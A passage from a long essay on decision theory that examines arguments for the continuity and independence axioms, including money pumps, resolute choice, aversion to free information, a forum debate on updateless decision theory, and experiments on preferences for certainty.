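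Stefánsson's example has ten outcomes, only outcome 1 is catastrophic, and "far enough" means at least seven places higher. An agent with outcome 3 would accept some risk of catastrophe for a chance of outcome 10, but an agent with outcome 4 would not. Stefánsson shows that these conditions are consistent with refusing to risk catastrophe for a small improvement. He admits that counting places works poorly if the gaps between outcomes are unequal. He also notes that someone who refuses such risks might reject even distance continuity because they think no improvement justifies any risk of catastrophe, though he finds that view too extreme. A boundary also remains between outcomes 1 and 2, since an agent with outcome 2 accepts no risk of outcome 1 for a chance of outcome 3, however slight the differences between the outcomes. The agent that rewards a guaranteed minimum needs no such boundary.

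### Almost a money pump

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson tries to show that violating continuity is irrational. He defends the other axioms by describing agents that violate them and end up paying for something they could have kept for free, even though they know in advance which offers they will get. For continuity, he finds only what he calls "almost a money-pump argument".

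His version of continuity resembles the Archimedean condition. Given completeness, transitivity and independence, an agent can violate it in only two ways when one outcome is best, another is in the middle and a third is worst. It may prefer the middle outcome to every gamble between the other two, or it may prefer every such gamble to the middle outcome. Gustafsson calls the resulting set-ups the Lexi-Pessimist Pump and the Lexi-Optimist Pump. Someone who would like a second candy bar but would accept no risk of sudden death to get it is a pessimist in this sense, and so is the ruin-averse agent. The pessimist's case goes as follows:

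1. The agent prefers 4,000 to 3,000, and prefers 3,000 to any gamble between 4,000 and 0.
2. A strict preference should survive some small cost, so the agent also prefers, say, 3,500 to 3,000.
3. By transitivity, it prefers a sure 3,500 to every gamble between 4,000 and 0.
4. Suppose that it holds a gamble that pays 4,000 with probability q and otherwise nothing. An exploiter offers to replace the gamble with a sure 4,000 for a fee of 500. The agent accepts, however close q is to 1.

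If q is 0.999999, the exploiter collects 500 in return for a one-in-a-million chance of having to provide 4,000. As q approaches 1, the fee stays the same while that chance shrinks towards zero. The ruin-averse agent would even pay 3,999 and keep 1. Gustafsson proposes that a rational agent never pays a fixed amount for a change that is arbitrarily likely to make no difference except for the payment. The optimist pays a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small chance of the best outcome. A possible defence is that the optimist values that outcome infinitely more than the worst one. Gustafsson replies that such an agent should then pay any finite amount for the tiniest chance of it, which he thinks is fanatical.

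Gustafsson's argument here is weaker than his arguments for the other axioms because the agent gets something for its money. In his money pump for independence, the agent ends up worse off in every state of the world than if it had refused all the offers. The ruin-averse agent ends up better off in the one state in a million in which it would have lost everything, and it cares more about that state than about the fee. Gustafsson concedes that his principle for this case may be less plausible than the ban on paying for what one could have kept for free.

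The principle also comes close to assuming what he wants to prove. An agent with a continuous V that prefers more money will refuse to pay any fixed fee to remove the remaining risk once q is close enough to 1, but the agent that adds 300 to sure outcomes will pay 200 at every q below 1. A jump at certainty amounts to a willingness to pay a fixed fee to remove a vanishing risk, so someone who defends the jump has little reason to accept the principle. The ruin-averse agent satisfies the other three axioms, so Gustafsson's pumps for those axioms do not work against it.

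### Can a computer have these preferences?

In an online discussion of the axioms, one commenter defended continuity by arguing that any agent people build will be computable and every computable function of real numbers is continuous, so the agent's utility function must be continuous.

The mathematical claim depends on how the computer receives a real number. Suppose it reads the chance of ruin one digit at a time. If the digits so far are 0.00000, the chance might be exactly 0 or very slightly higher, and no finite number of zeros settles which. A program that has to give one answer at exactly 0 and a very different answer just above 0 can therefore never safely answer at 0. The ruin-averse agent has the same problem when two options have exactly the same chance of ruin, because the program compares digits forever and never gets to expected money. An expected-utility maximiser cannot always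 detect exact ties either, but it loses almost nothing by choosing either option once their values are very close.

The difficulty disappears if the probabilities are given in a finite form, such as fractions. A computer can check whether two fractions are equal, so a short program can carry out the ruin-averse agent's ranking. The commenter also conceded that the continuity axiom, which concerns preferences, differs from continuity of a utility function. Another participant replied that an agent that violates the axiom has no real-valued utility function at all, so the argument shows at most that builders should not give it one. They also asked whether the argument would apply to people too, if people are computable. Computability gives designers a practical reason to avoid rules that depend on exact equality, but it does not show that such preferences are irrational.

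### Chichilnisky's axioms for catastrophes

Whether preferences are continuous also depends on which lotteries count as close to each other. In *The topology of fear*, Chichilnisky (2009) argues that the usual definition of closeness makes expected utility neglect rare catastrophes. She represents states of the world as real numbers and describes a lottery by the utility it gives in each state. A ranking is insensitive to rare events if, for any two lotteries, there is a positive probability such that changing their outcomes on any less likely event, even in different ways, leaves their order unchanged. Expected utility is insensitive in this sense when utilities are bounded.

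Chichilnisky proves that insensitivity to rare events is equivalent to monotone continuity, an axiom used by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Roughly, this axiom requires a strict preference to stay the same when outcomes change only on a small enough event. Her three replacement axioms require the value W of a lottery to be linear and continuous in the utilities, sensitive to rare events, and sensitive to frequent events. Continuity has a different meaning here, because two lotteries are close only if their utilities are close in almost every state.

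For an illustration, let the state be the height of the worst flood of the century, with no upper limit, and let

W = ½ × expected utility + ½ × the utility approached as floods get higher and higher.

Suppose one plan gives a utility of 3,000 unless the flood exceeds some enormous height, which has a one-in-a-billion chance, and otherwise gives 0. Its expected utility is almost 3,000, but its utility in the most extreme floods is 0, so W is about 1,500. A plan that always gives 1,600 is therefore better. Raising the height at which the first plan fails does not help, because it still fails in all the higher floods. W is not continuous in the usual sense, since it jumps from about 1,500 to 3,000 when the risk of failure disappears. This does not count as a jump in Chichilnisky's sense, because a plan that fails in some range of floods is never close to one that always gives 3,000.

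She proves that every W satisfying her axioms combines an expected utility with a second part like this one. The second part is purely finitely additive, so it can give full weight to "the flood exceeds h metres" for every h, although no flood exceeds every height. She suggests that the theory supports maximising expected utility while minimising the worst losses in a catastrophe. She also cites evidence that extreme fear activates particular regions of the brain, which is relevant to how people choose but does not show that choosing this way is rational.

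The theory does not represent the preferences of the two lexicographic agents. Ranking by the guaranteed minimum violates the requirement that W be linear, because the minimum of a sum of payoffs can exceed the sum of the minimums. W is also not a function on lotteries, because it depends on more than the probabilities of the payoffs. If a plan gives 0 only for floods within a narrow range of heights, with the same one-in-a-billion chance, W is almost 3,000 instead of 1,500. With only finitely many states, the purely finitely additive part disappears and W reduces to expected utility.

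## What fails over time when independence is dropped

An agent whose V is continuous and respects dominance never picks a dominated lottery in a single choice, but it can end up with one if it chooses in stages. The agent with rank-dependent utility, where u(x) = x and w(p) = p/(2 − p), values A at 3,000, B at 2,667, C at 429 and D at 444, so it prefers A to B and D to C. These preferences conflict when C and D are resolved in two stages.

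### One choice in two stages

Suppose the agent goes through the following steps.

1. It picks either A or B as its prize.
2. A draw leaves it with nothing three times out of four.
3. If it survives the draw and holds B, it may swap B for A for a fee of 300.

Picking A and keeping it amounts to C, and picking B and keeping it amounts to D. The agent prefers D, so before the draw it plans to take B. If it survives the draw, it compares a sure 3,000 with a lottery worth 2,667. It would pay up to 333 to swap, so it pays the 300. Viewed from before the draw, these choices give a 25 percent chance of 2,700, which is worth 386. The agent could have picked A and had C, which gives the same chance of 3,000, without paying anything.

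Comparing this agent with two others that choose A and D shows that continuity does not help. The table gives the most each agent would pay after the draw to swap B for A, and the most it would pay before the draw, regardless of the result, to have D instead of C.

| Agent | After the draw | Before the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-dependent, continuous V | 333 | 16 |
| Bonus of 300 for sure outcomes, discontinuous V | 100 | 50 |
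| Guaranteed minimum first, no V | anything below 3,000 | nothing |

The last agent pays nothing before the draw because a fee it is certain to pay would lower its guaranteed minimum below 0. The ruin-averse agent, which also has no V, chooses A and C and so never wants to change its plan. Whether an agent wants to change its plan depends on whether it satisfies independence, which it can do with or without a continuous V.

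### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

The agent that pays the 300 is naive. It picks the plan with the highest V without considering whether it will carry the plan out. A sophisticated agent works backwards from the last step. It foresees that if it picks B it will pay to swap, which makes picking B worth 386. Picking A is worth 429, so it picks A and ends up with C. This agent avoids the fee, but it would have preferred D. Before the draw, it will pay up to 16, the difference between D and C, to have the swap cancelled, because it expects to swap if it still can.

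The philosopher Edward McClennen described a third kind of agent in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. A resolute agent compares all the plans at the start, adopts the best one and carries it out, even if it would choose differently if it were starting afresh partway through. Here it picks B, refuses the swap and ends up with D.

| Agent | Before the draw | After a successful draw | Result | V at the start |
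|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Picks B | Pays 300 for A | 25 percent chance of 2,700 | 386 |
| Sophisticated | Picks A | Keeps A | C | 429 |
| Sophisticated, can cancel the swap for 10 | Pays 10, picks B | Keeps B | D, minus 10 for certain | 434 |
| Resolute | Picks B | Keeps B | D | 444 |

The resolute agent does best by the standards that all the agents share at the start. But after a successful draw, it turns down an option that then seems worth 333 more than the one it keeps.

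### Risks already borne

Mark Machina argued in 1989 that the conflict arises only if the agent, having survived the draw, evaluates A and B as though the draw had never taken place. He thought this was a mistake for someone who violates independence, because the agent has borne a 75 percent risk of getting nothing, and that risk can still affect how it values what is left. It should go on comparing C with D, and so should still prefer B. In our example, it would not pay for the swap and would accept A only if given at least 111, since a 25 percent chance of 3,111 is exactly as good to it as D.

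In Machina's example, a mother has one treat and two children. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. After the toss, the losing child points out that she prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child outright, and asks her to toss again. She refuses because that child has already had a chance. Her refusal is sensible, but it depends on the child's chance of winning the first toss, which has passed.

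However, this reply makes the agent's choice depend on how likely it was to face the choice. If the chance of surviving the draw is q, the agent prefers A when q is above 50 percent and B when q is below. At exactly 50 percent, both plans are worth 1,000. Two agents with the same tastes, offered the same A and B today, will therefore choose differently if one had a 60 percent chance of getting the offer and the other had a 40 percent chance. The agent also needs to know which past chance events to count in q. If it counts every one that led to the choice, and it would have had nothing otherwise, q is tiny. It will then rank its options almost exactly by expected money, and its preference for certainty will have almost no effect.

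A resolute agent has a similar problem, because its choice depends on when it makes its plan. It takes B if it hears about the offer before the draw, but A if it hears about it afterwards.

### Hammond's theorem

The economist Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that these difficulties are unavoidable. As *On The Independence Axiom* explains, he proved that two conditions on choices over time together imply independence. One is dynamic consistency, which requires the agent to carry out the plans it makes. The other is consequentialism, which here means that a choice depends only on what is still possible when the agent makes it. (The word has a different meaning in ethics.)

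Independence follows from consequentialism and dynamic consistency, if dynamic consistency means that a plan is among the best before the draw exactly when carrying it out is among the best choices after it. Suppose the agent gets to choose between p and q with probability λ, and otherwise receives r. By consequentialism, choosing p is among the best choices after the draw exactly when p ≽ q, whatever r is. Before the draw, planning to choose p is among the best plans exactly when λp + (1 − λ)r ≽ λq + (1 − λ)r. By dynamic consistency, these two conditions are equivalent, which is what independence requires.

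An agent that chooses A and D must therefore give something up. The naive agent gives up dynamic consistency, while the resolute agent and Machina's agent give up consequentialism. The sophisticated agent carries out its plans, but only because it first discards any it would later abandon, including the one it likes best.

The proof also assumes that the agent values a plan only by its final probabilities, and an agent can give up that assumption instead. The people in Fishburn's example gave it up by changing their answer when the odds were split into two stages. They chose before the first draw what they would have chosen after it, so they had no reason to change their minds after the draw. But no V on lotteries describes their preferences, because those depended on how the odds were split as well as on the final probabilities.

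Long before Hammond's theorem, Maurice Allais distinguished choices made before a draw from choices made after it and rejected the inference from one to the other. He argued that the difference is relevant because before the draw the agent can still care about the whole distribution.

### The money pump for independence

The sophisticated agent's payment of 10 to cancel the swap is an instance of the money pump that Gustafsson uses against violations of independence in *Money-Pump Arguments*. His agent starts with the lottery D. An exploiter offers to replace it with D minus 10 and make no further offers. If the agent refuses and then survives the draw, the exploiter will offer to swap its B for A at no charge. The agent knows this in advance and foresees that it would accept the swap, so refusing the first offer amounts to choosing C. It values C at 429 and D minus 10 at 434, so it accepts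 the first offer. If it had refused both offers, it would have kept D and been 10 better off however the draws turned out.

The argument needs little besides the two preferences. It assumes that an agent that strictly prefers one lottery to another would still prefer it after paying some small fee whatever the outcome. This holds for the rank-dependent agent but not for the agent that ranks lotteries by their guaranteed minimum. The latter would still accept a fee payable only out of its winnings, because a 20 percent chance of 3,990 guarantees no less than C does and has more expected money, although D dominates it. The argument also assumes that the agent reasons backwards. This assumption is safer here than in many decision trees because the choice that backward reasoning recommends ends the tree, so the agent never has to predict how it would behave after making an irrational choice.

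Gustafsson gives a separate money pump for Allais's problem. A coin toss decides which of the two less attractive lotteries the agent holds. If the coin lands heads, the agent holds an 11 percent chance of $1 million and will pay a little to swap it for a 10 percent chance of $5 million. If it lands tails, the agent holds an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 10 percent chance of $5 million, and will pay a little to swap this lottery for a sure $1 million. Before the toss, the agent has a 5 percent chance of $5 million, a 50 percent chance of $1 million and a 45 percent chance of nothing. The two swaps leave these chances unchanged, so the agent pays whichever way the coin lands without improving the chances it had before the toss. If it foresees this, it will pay a smaller amount beforehand to avoid being offered the swaps, and it could have kept that money too.

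### Can an agent rationally be resolute?

Both pumps rely on a principle that Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, which says that what it is rational to choose doesn't depend on parts of the decision tree the agent can no longer reach. Resolute agents violate this principle. Gustafsson finds six accounts of resolute choice in the literature and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments. The accounts differ over what makes an agent keep B when it would prefer A.

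The simplest account is that the agent acts against its preference. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because a full description of the outcomes already includes everything the agent cares about. After the draw, A has replaced C as the alternative to B, and the agent prefers A to B. So even if the plan was worth making because it gave the agent D instead of C, that benefit is no longer a reason to follow it.

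Perhaps the agent changes its preferences when it adopts the plan, and afterwards prefers B. It then avoids the money pump only by dropping the preferences that the pump was meant to discredit. Or perhaps the plan leaves the agent unable to swap. In that case, making the plan is a form of precommitment, and it belongs in the decision tree as a further option. An exploiter can choose a situation in which that option is missing or its drawbacks outweigh the gain.

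Other defenders say that the agent cares about keeping to its plans. Some call this a second-order preference, but Gustafsson argues that it belongs among the agent's ordinary preferences if it affects what the agent wants overall. "A, having broken my plan" is then a different outcome from A. He objects that having made a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it, and that wanting to avoid being pumped is like honouring a sunk cost once the chance to keep the money has gone. On the remaining account, the agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to. This can help an agent that cannot compare two options, but not ours, which strictly prefers A.

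These objections are strong against an agent that wants to swap and stops itself, but weaker against Machina's agent, which does not want to swap because it still values B as part of D, whether or not it made a plan. Gustafsson can exclude this agent only by insisting that unreachable parts of the tree are irrelevant, and he acknowledges that this substantially restricts what an agent may rationally prefer. The restriction is very close to Hammond's consequentialism, and anyone who rejects independence after thinking about it is likely to reject that too. The objection about the 50 percent threshold is more persuasive against Machina's agent, since it is hard to believe that the right choice between A and B depends on how lucky one was to be offered them.

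### Refusing free information

An agent that violates independence will sometimes refuse free information that is relevant to its choice. Suppose our agent must choose between C and D, and someone offers to tell it first whether the 25 percent draw has succeeded. If it accepts and hears that the draw succeeded, it will choose A over B. If the draw failed, its choice makes no difference. Accepting therefore gives it C, worth 429. If it refuses, it chooses D, worth 444, so it will pay up to 16 not to be told.

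Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, shows that every violation of independence leads to a case like this. Suppose an agent prefers p to q but prefers a mixture containing q to the same mixture containing p. Before choosing between the mixtures, it will not want to know whether it will get the part that differs. Wakker assumes only that the agent can foresee its later choice. He does not assume that it approves of that choice, because this would amount to assuming dynamic consistency, which he regards as more or less equivalent to independence.

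An expected-utility maximiser never has a reason to refuse. I. J. Good proved this in 1967. The expected utility of an option is the average of its expected utilities given each thing the agent might learn, weighted by how likely the agent is to learn it. If EU(a | s) is the expected utility of option a given information s, then

max over a of Σ P(s) EU(a | s) ≤ Σ P(s) × [max over a of EU(a | s)].

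The left side is the value of choosing now, and the right side is the value of choosing after learning s. They are equal only if some option is best whatever the agent learns. The rank-dependent V is not an average in this sense. B is worth 2,667 to the agent after a successful draw, and a quarter of that is 667, but the agent values D at only 444.

*Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow 2019) gives an example with Buchak's risk function r(p) = p² and utility equal to money. An agent holds one of 100 tickets and must choose between a safe lottery that pays $1,000 whatever its ticket and a risky one that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on the rest. The agent values the safe lottery at 1,000 and the risky one at 990, so it chooses the safe one. If it learned that its ticket was among the first 11, the risky lottery would be a 10 in 11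 chance of $2,000, worth about 1,653, and it would switch. If it learned that its ticket was not, both lotteries would pay $1,000. Learning which group its ticket is in therefore amounts to choosing the risky lottery, which the agent values less, so it would rather not know. According to Campbell-Moore and Salow, anyone with Allais's preferences will refuse this information in one or the other of Allais's two choices.

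Buchak's *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) explains such refusals by the risk of misleading evidence, which leads the agent to a worse result than it would have had without it. In the ticket example, learning the group costs the agent $1,000 if it holds ticket 1 and gains it $1,000 if it holds any of the next ten. For an expected-utility maximiser, the possible benefits of free evidence always make up for the risk of being misled. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may judge that they don't, and on Buchak's view this judgement can be rational.

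She also suggested that refusing evidence might still be a fault in the agent as an inquirer, even when it serves the agent's practical aims. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue against this. If an agent seeks accurate beliefs with the same attitude to risk, the chance that evidence will make its beliefs less accurate can outweigh the more likely gain in accuracy. They do not say whether we should accept this result or reject Buchak's theory because of it.

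The aversion does not extend to complete information. *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory* (Schlee) shows that an agent that satisfies a weak dominance axiom never loses by learning everything before it chooses. If our agent can learn the results of both the 25 percent draw and the 80 percent draw, it will take 4,000 whenever B would win and 3,000 when only A would pay. This gives it a 20 percent chance of 4,000 and a 5 percent chance of 3,000, a lottery that dominates both C and D and is worth 540. The agent would therefore pay up to 95 to learn both results, although it would pay 16 to avoid learning only the result of the 25 percent draw.

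Resolute agents have no reason to refuse information, because they can still take B after hearing it. Campbell-Moore and Salow call this solution somewhat trivial. A resolute agent avoids the harm by ignoring what it has learned, which leaves it open to Gustafsson's objections.

One can also reverse the argument and say that whatever makes it reasonable to choose A and D makes it reasonable to stay uninformed. Wakker accepts that people have many good reasons to avoid information, such as fear of bad news or of responsibility, but he would include those in the description of the outcomes. He admits that this can look circular, since any counterexample becomes a case in which something else has changed. He therefore offers the result partly as a proposal about how decision theorists should set up their models. Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*,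 likewise calls the defence ingenious but points out that it addresses a particular set-up, in which lotteries are only probability distributions over prizes. Within that set-up the agent does refuse information, which seems a more serious problem than the money pump, because the agent may never meet an exploiter but will often have the chance to learn something before it decides.

### The debate on LessWrong

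The same dispute has run for years on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. The usual argument there has been that one ought to give up a preference that other people can exploit. In our example, an agent that holds C pays a penny before the draw to have D instead. If the draw succeeds, it pays another penny to change B back into A, which leaves it with what it started with, less two pennies.

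*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay posted there in 2026, argues that this conclusion does not follow. Hammond's theorem shows that independence is sufficient for avoiding exploitation, but not that it is necessary. An agent can remain dynamically consistent while giving up consequentialism, as McClennen's resolute agent does. The essay compares independence with Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried to prove for two thousand years before some explored geometry without it.

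The logical point is correct. The essay also claimed that sophisticated agents are safe. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in the comments that they can end up paying for something they could have kept for free, and the author accepted this in a note. Thornley also cited Gustafsson's case against resolute choice. The author replied that an agent whose preferences concern whole trajectories never acts against its preferences or changes them, because it has the same preference at every step. This is essentially Machina's position, and it has the same strengths and weaknesses.

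Several commenters agreed that one can safely drop independence but saw little reason to do so. The essay defends Allais's preferences by saying that someone with a large safety net can take more risk. One commenter pointed out that most people do the opposite. They choose the safe option when both options share an 89 percent chance of $1 million, and take the risk when both share an 89 percent chance of nothing. The same commenter thought it odd to reject money pumps because they waste money and then accept a rule that makes an agent turn down options it prefers.

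The essay's main positive example is ergodicity economics, a research programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters, which recommends maximising the long-run growth rate of wealth. Suppose a gambler repeatedly stakes everything on a fair coin flip that raises wealth by 50 percent or cuts it by 40 percent. Expected wealth grows by 5 percent a round. After 100 rounds it is about 130 times the original stake, but the typical gambler has only about half a percent of that stake left, because one win and one loss multiply wealth by 0.9. A gambler following Peters's rule would refuse the bet. The essay claims that the rule violates independence because it uses logarithms when gains compound and plain money when they add up, so the choice between two gambles can depend on what accompanies them.

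The best objection in the comments is that an expected-utility maximiser with u(x) = log x also refuses the coin, yet satisfies independence. Such an agent changes its bets when the circumstances change, but its ranking of lotteries over final wealth stays the same. The author answered that the two rules differ when gains add rather than compound, since the logarithm still makes an agent cautious there, and that his rule ranks wealth together with the process that produced it. But then the rule does not rank lotteries in the independence axiom's sense, so it cannot be an example of a ranking that violates the axiom. Another commenter argued that the rule violates completeness instead, because no single transformation of wealth suits both a gamble that compounds and one that does not.

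The essay also discusses two older posts that defend expected utility. In 2009 Stuart Armstrong argued that an agent without independence will come close to maximising expected utility if it considers many independent gambles together. Our agent, for example, refuses B when it can have A, but it values 100 independent copies of B at about 314,000 and 100 copies of A at only 300,000. If it decides on each offer separately, it turns down a package it would have accepted. The essay correctly replies that Armstrong's result fails when gains compound, but the gains from many gambles simply add up.

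Benja Fallenstein argued in 2012 for something stronger. She imagined a perfectly rational machine that chooses once, from among complete plans for every situation it might meet. If one possible discovery would make one plan better than another, and the only other possible discovery would make it no worse, then the machine should already prefer the first plan. The essay concedes that independence is almost trivially true for such a machine, but this concedes too much. A machine that chooses one plan and carries it out is a resolute agent, and it could use the rank-dependent V to choose D without anyone being able to exploit it. Fallenstein's argument depends on her principle about discoveries, which is close to a restatement of independence. The agent in our example violates that principle, because it prefers the plan to take B even though news of a successful draw would make the plan to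 take A better and news of a failed draw would leave the two equal.

### Updateless decision theory

The last part of the essay's case comes from updateless decision theory, which researchers on the forum developed for problems in which another party predicts the agent's choices. An updateless agent follows the policy that was best before it observed anything, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation. It does this instead of choosing the best action given what it has just observed. In 2022 Scott Garrabrant commented that every argument for utility functions he knew of assumes that an agent stops caring about the possible worlds its observations rule out. He concluded that if updateless agents still care about those worlds, the arguments fail and expected utility is a mistake. *On The Independence Axiom* takes this as separate support for dropping the axiom.

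In the two-stage example, an updateless agent with the rank-dependent V adopts the policy of taking B and follows it after the draw, so nobody can money-pump it and it has no reason to refuse information. Updateless choice therefore makes it safe to violate independence, but does not require an agent to do so. An updateless expected-utility maximiser ranks the two plans before the draw just as it ranks A and B after it. One commenter similarly said that an updateless agent can violate independence in its individual actions and still satisfy it when choosing a policy. Another, who had helped to originate updateless decision theory, recalled that its first version maximised expected utility, although for uncertainty about mathematics this was only a placeholder until someone found a better rule.

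Updateless agents also face the problem of when to fix their strategy. One commenter disliked resolute choice because it needs a special time for doing this, and outside simple examples there is no such time. In a case like ours, the starting point makes no difference to an expected-utility maximiser, but an agent that likes certainty reaches a different answer depending on whether it starts before or after the draw.

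## What experiments say about a jump at certainty

Someone who chooses A over B and D over C may have a V that jumps at certainty, or a continuous V that falls steeply as certainty disappears. Experimenters can try to tell these apart by offering lotteries with an almost certain outcome. If V jumps and the person otherwise maximises expected utility, choices should change when a probability falls from 1 to 0.99, but hardly change when it falls from 0.99 to 0.98. If V is continuous, the change should be more gradual.

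### Choices at probability 1, 0.99 and 0.98

Andreoni and Sprenger surveyed 134 students at the University of California, San Diego. Each student made one of three choices, depending on the last digit of their ID number.

| Safer option | Riskier option | Students | Chose the safer option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million for sure | 99 percent chance of 50 million | 52 | 42.3 percent |
| 99 percent chance of 10 million | 98 percent chance of 50 million | 40 | 22.5 percent |
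| 98 percent chance of 10 million | 97 percent chance of 50 million | 42 | 31.0 percent |

If u(0) = 0, an expected-utility maximiser takes the sure 10 million only if its utility is more than 0.99 times that of 50 million. The required ratio is slightly lower in the other two rows, so anyone who takes the safer option in the first row should take it in all three. The share of people taking the safer option fell by about 20 percentage points between the first and second rows (p = 0.046). The rise between the second and third rows was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

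A jump predicts this pattern, but so does a steep continuous function. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated the weighting function

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61,

which is continuous and becomes extremely steep near 1. It gives 0.99 a weight of 0.912, 0.98 a weight of 0.871 and 0.97 a weight of 0.840. An agent with these weights takes the safer option if the ratio of utilities is above 0.912 in the first row, 0.956 in the second and 0.965 in the third. The share choosing the safer option should therefore fall sharply and then only a little. With about 40 students in each of the last two groups, the survey had little chance of detecting a small fall.

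The first result is fragile too. If one fewer student had chosen the sure 10 million, the p-value would have been about 0.07. The first row also does not differ significantly from the third. The choices were hypothetical, and each student made only one, so the survey cannot show that any individual's preference changed.

### Uncertainty equivalents

Andreoni and Sprenger (2011), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, collected more detailed evidence, with real payments. Consider a lottery that pays $10 with probability p and $30 otherwise. Its uncertainty equivalent is the probability q for which the person finds a q chance of $30, and nothing otherwise, exactly as good. For an expected-utility maximiser with u(0) = 0,

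q = 1 − p(1 − u(10)/u(30)),

so a graph of q against p is a straight line that slopes down.

Other theories predict different graphs. With the 1992 weighting function, q falls faster and faster as p approaches 1, while with disappointment aversion the graph flattens out. With a separate utility function for sure outcomes, the graph is straight for every p below 1, and q jumps up at p = 1. For example, if u(x) = x and the agent adds a bonus of 3 to sure outcomes, q is about 37 percent at p = 0.95 and 43 percent at p = 1.

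The experiment used eight values of p, from 0.05 to 1, and three pairs of prizes: $10 and $30, $30 and $50, and $10 and $50. For each combination, 76 students worked down a list of choices in which q rose from 5 to 99 percent, mostly in steps of 5 points. The row where a student switched gave that student's uncertainty equivalent. The experimenters paid each student for one randomly selected choice.

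Up to p = 0.75, the average answers lay close to a straight line for all three pairs of prizes. For $10 and $30, a line through the averages at p = 0.05 and p = 0.75 would reach about 48 percent at p = 1, but the average there was 54 percent, slightly higher than at p = 0.95. The bend was smaller for $30 and $50, and there was none for $10 and $50.

Of the 76 students, 29 (38 percent) gave a higher q at p = 1 than at p = 0.95 for at least one pair of prizes. With prizes of $10 and $30, this amounts to ranking a sure $10 above a lottery that pays $10 with probability 0.95 and $30 otherwise, although the lottery dominates it. The other students' answers followed a nearly straight line all the way to certainty. Andreoni and Sprenger therefore conclude that expected utility works well except near certainty, where it fails for about 40 percent of people.

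Andreoni and Sprenger reject the 1992 weighting function because the graph bends the wrong way. Yet when the same students stated which sure amounts they considered as good as various chances of $30, their answers fitted that function's usual shape. The shape was strongest among the students who violated dominance most often, so Andreoni and Sprenger suspect that it is a by-product of comparing lotteries with sure amounts. Disappointment aversion fits the bend, and a slight curvature below p = 0.75 is evidence for it over a jump. But Gul's version does not allow violations of dominance, so it cannot account for the 38 percent who violated it. Andreoni and Sprenger prefer a model with separate utility functions for sure and risky outcomes because it is simpler, though they concede that a continuous variant of this model would be almost impossible to tell from disappointment aversion.

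The violations of dominance are therefore better evidence against functions that respect dominance than against continuous ones. A continuous function that violates dominance could fit every answer, because the experiment included no probabilities between 0.95 and 1. The experiment would also have missed some jumps. For example, the agent that rewards a guaranteed minimum has a V that jumps at certainty, but its q would follow a straight line right up to p = 1, because a sure $10 has the same minimum as a lottery over $10 and $30.

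### Errors in a list of choices

On the straight line for $10 and $30, q falls by only about 2.5 points between p = 0.95 and p = 1, which is half a step on the list. A student who switched one or two rows too late at p = 1 could therefore appear to violate dominance. Students appeared to violate it in 17.5 percent of the comparisons between these two probabilities, against 4.3 percent of those that did not involve certainty. However, the lower figure includes comparisons such as p = 0.05 with p = 0.75, where such a small error would not produce an apparent violation. Students also always reached p = 1 last.

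Random errors explain the bend in the averages less easily. If the same share of students switched at random for every p, the average would be a mix of a straight line and a flat one, which is still a straight line.

However, the averages for the three pairs of prizes are inconsistent with one another. At p = 1, students on average found a sure $10 as good as a 54 percent chance of $30, and a sure $30 as good as a 75 percent chance of $50. An expected-utility maximiser with these answers would find a sure $10 as good as about a 41 percent chance of $50 (0.54 × 0.75), but the students' average answer was 52 percent. Differences between students probably account for only a few percentage points of this gap. A bonus for certainty would widen it, because the 75 percent would include a bonus for the sure $30 that does not apply to a chance of $30, so the predicted figure would be below 41 percent.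 One possible reason for the gap is that people who are unsure tend to switch near the middle of the list.

Vieider (2016), in *Certainty preference, random choice, and loss aversion*, showed that switching at random can look like a preference for certainty. He was responding to a study in Afghanistan, co-written by Sprenger, that used two lists. The first compared a sure 150 with various chances of 450, and the second replaced the sure 150 with a coin flip between 150 and 450. People seemed much more cautious when one option was certain. But someone who switches at a random row also looks cautious on the first list and risk-seeking on the second.

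Vieider added a third list, which compared a 50 percent chance of 150 with various chances of 450. It has no sure option, but random switching makes people look more cautious on it than on either of the other lists. He tried all three lists with 865 villagers in India, for real money. If u(0) = 0 and u(450) = 1, a higher u(150) means more caution. The estimated u(150) was 0.53 on the list with a sure 150, 0.33 on the coin-flip list and 0.71 on the new list. People looked most cautious on a list with no sure option, which a preference for certainty cannot explain.

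The wording of the question also had a large effect. Vieider first found the chance of 450 that each villager was willing to take instead of a sure 150, then asked what sure amount was as good as that chance. The average answer was about 236 rather than 150. He attributes the difference to loss aversion, because people tend to regard anything less than a fixed sure amount as a loss. His results do not directly refute the 2011 experiment, which used different lists, but they weaken its evidence for a jump.

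### A lottery worth less than its worst prize

Gneezy, List and Wu reported an even stranger preference in 2006, which they called the uncertainty effect. As Andreoni and Sprenger describe the experiment, it divided 60 University of Chicago students into three equal groups. One group stated how much they would pay for a $50 gift certificate from a local bookstore, another for a $100 certificate, and the third for a lottery with an even chance of either. The procedure gave students a reason to answer honestly, and 5 percent of them received $100 to carry out their decision.

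On average, students offered significantly less for the lottery than for the $50 certificate, although the lottery could not give them anything worse. Gneezy, List and Wu suggested that a person might think of the lottery as a $75 certificate with some risk attached, value that certificate at $35, and then lower the value to $15 because of the uncertainty. A separate utility function for sure outcomes produces the same violation of dominance.

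Uri Simonsohn reproduced the effect in 2009, and Doron Sonsino found something similar in the bids of about 30 percent of participants in internet auctions. The original researchers had not found it when the same person valued both options, and they thought it did not occur with money. Andreoni and Sprenger regard their 2011 results as evidence that it can occur within one person's valuations and with money, although the students in their experiment never directly compared a dominated option with a dominating one.

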